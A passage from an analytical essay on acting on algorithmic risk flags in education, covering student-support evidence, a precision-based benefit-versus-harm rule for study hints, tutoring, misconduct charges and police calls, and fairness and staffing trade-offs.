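Susnjak and colleagues studied 1,859 students at Massey University in New Zealand who received emails, calls or other support between 2022 and 2024. Staff used a daily prediction of each student's success as a main guide to whom to contact. Support was not randomly assigned, so the researchers matched these students with similar ones who had no recorded support. Supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses that year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.17 to 1.34. Their overall share of courses passed was 14 points higher,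 but the gain in progress towards a degree could have been zero.

The overall figures appear to overstate the effect of support. By the end of the year, supported students had failed 3.6 fewer courses in total, but only 0.78 of that difference arose during the year of support. Few students had received support in more than one year, so most of the gap probably existed before that year. This suggests the matching was imperfect, and the same problem could have inflated the 0.78.

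More intensive contact doesn't necessarily work better. TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, commissioned randomised trials at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam universities, which it describes in *New report using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions*. Some at-risk students received an email about support, while others also received a phone call. Engagement afterwards was almost identical in both groups, according to Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit*. Because both groups got the email, the trials can't show whether the email itself helped.

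The evidence therefore supports offering help to students at risk, at least when the help is cheap, but it is less informative about the flags. At the Open University, for example, both groups had the same kind of prediction and only the contact differed. A main finding of *Lost in Translation* (2022), based on interviews with 15 education experts about machine-learning research in their field, is that a prediction is useful when staff can tell from it what to do next. Prediction can do harm when it becomes the goal.

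### When is a flag worth acting on?

A simple rule combines the error rate with the stakes. Let p be precision, B the average benefit of acting on a correct flag and H the average harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting on flags is worthwhile only if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

This is the same as requiring B / H to be greater than (1 − p) / p. At 25 per cent precision, as in the earlier proctoring example, the benefit must be more than three times the harm. At 10 per cent it must be more than nine times the harm, and at 75 per cent more than a third of it. Suppose an institution acts on unreviewed flags that are right a quarter of the time:

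| What follows the flag | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong | Is the benefit over three times the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study hint | The student may fix a problem early | Brief worry or irritation | Probably |
| Offer of tutoring | Some chance of avoiding failure | Wasted time, perhaps a discouraging label | Probably, if the tutoring works |
| Misconduct charge | The university catches one cheat | Months of stress, perhaps a lost degree | No |
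| Call to the police | It may save a life | An arrest, a forced examination or a frightened child | Only if a gentler response would be much worse |

The hint passes as long as hints are rare enough for students to keep reading them.

Any estimate of tutoring's benefit has to account for the pupils it fails to help. In Wisconsin, about 70 of every 100 high-risk pupils graduated on time. If support added 5 of those graduates, the other 65 would have graduated on time without it, and 30 pupils didn't despite it. For each extra graduate, then, 13 pupils received help they didn't need. This is worthwhile if the unneeded help is an hour with a counsellor, less so if the high-risk label lowers teachers' expectations, and not at all if the support had no effect.

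Flags are far too unreliable to justify a misconduct charge on their own. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as letting one cheat go, at least 91 per cent of charges must be correct, but only 25 per cent of flags are. Reviewers who performed like Duolingo's proctors under the revised guidelines would raise that to about 50 per cent, assuming they rejected 13 per cent of correct flags. Even after review, a charge therefore needs evidence from outside the software.

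Calling the police is the hardest case, because saving a life is such a large benefit that the rule could seem to justify a call on almost any flag. The rule should count only the benefit a drastic response adds over the next milder one, rather than over doing nothing. If a trained person can read the message and phone a parent within minutes, calling the police straight away gains only those minutes. If nobody can reach the child or the family and the danger looks immediate, the added benefit may be very large.

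The same reasoning applies to thresholds. In the exam-risk study, lowering the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.30 added 9 correct flags and 11 wrong ones. Precision at the lower cut-off was 60 per cent overall, but only 45 per cent for the added flags. Lowering the cut-off was therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct flag exceeded the harm of a wrong one. A university that looked only at the overall figure would think a benefit two-thirds the size of the harm was enough.

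### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people. A student wrongly offered tutoring may still benefit from it, but a student wrongly charged with cheating gets nothing. If the class is large enough, a university could always claim that the other students' small gains from a stricter exam outweigh the harm to one honest student. That student would still have a right to hear the evidence and answer it, and such rights limit what an institution may do regardless of how the benefits and harms add up.

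A favourable average can also hide an unequal burden. If Black pupils who go on to graduate receive a high-risk label more often than White pupils who do, they bear more of the harm. An institution should therefore apply the rule to each group separately as well as to all pupils together.

An accurate label can still hurt a student. Townsend and her schoolmate Maurice Newton learned of Wisconsin's system only when a reporter contacted them, and were shocked that it used race. Newton objected that the words "high risk" don't motivate anyone to graduate. He was working three jobs, taking college courses and representing students on the district's board of education. The two students' accounts don't show how much harm the label did, but they describe a kind of harm that precision doesn't measure. Newton wanted schools to find out who needed practical help, such as housing, instead of predicting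 failure.

The rule doesn't account for students whom the system misses, or for the worry of students whom it watches but never flags. A proctoring program that makes thousands of candidates anxious does harm even if every flag is correct.

Finally, an institution that reviews no flags can't know their precision or tell whether it passes the test. Reviewing a random sample is enough. If it checked 100 flags and found 25 correct, the true precision would probably be between about 17 and 34 per cent, and the benefit would need to exceed the harm by a factor of between two and five. This estimate is precise enough to approve a study hint and reject an automatic penalty.

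### What to do when there are too few staff

A university that can review only 72 of its 650 flags could raise the threshold until the software produces about 72. Staff could then review every flag, so no honest student would be left with an unreviewed one. More cheats would escape, but the university was already missing most of them. When flags are accusations, this is usually the best choice because it limits them to the number staff can investigate.

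Random checks don't require a profile, but they are inefficient when the offence is rare. In the same example, reviewing 72 randomly chosen exams out of 10,000 would find one or two cases of cheating, while reviewing 72 randomly chosen flagged exams would find 18. Random checks make more sense when a check is quick and unintrusive, when the profile is barely better than chance, or when its bias is serious.

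If a university has more flags than its staff can read, it can at least hide the unread ones from markers and delete them after a few weeks, so that they have no consequences. This is an easy way to protect honest students, but it doesn't help a student whose dropout warning is deleted unread. Flags meant to support students should instead trigger an automatic offer of help. Self-harm alerts need a prompt response from a person, so a school that has nobody to read them at night shouldn't let families believe that someone is watching.

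The remaining option is to avoid profiling individuals. Madaio and colleagues give the most radical argument for this. They object that fairness research usually compares error rates between groups and assumes the technology is beneficial. A tool could be equally accurate for everyone and still reproduce an unjust school system, for example by treating the effects of poor schools as facts about the pupils in them. They want researchers to consider refusing or dismantling some educational AI as well as improving it.

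This argument is strongest where a school or state can act on the cause without identifying individuals, as Wisconsin could by putting more money into its five weakest high schools. It is less convincing where help has to reach a particular person, because a struggling pupil in a good school may go unnoticed without some kind of warning. With cheating, a university can often change the assessment instead of running essays through a detector. It could move some of the marks to a supervised exam, although this would disadvantage students who think slowly or write badly under pressure.
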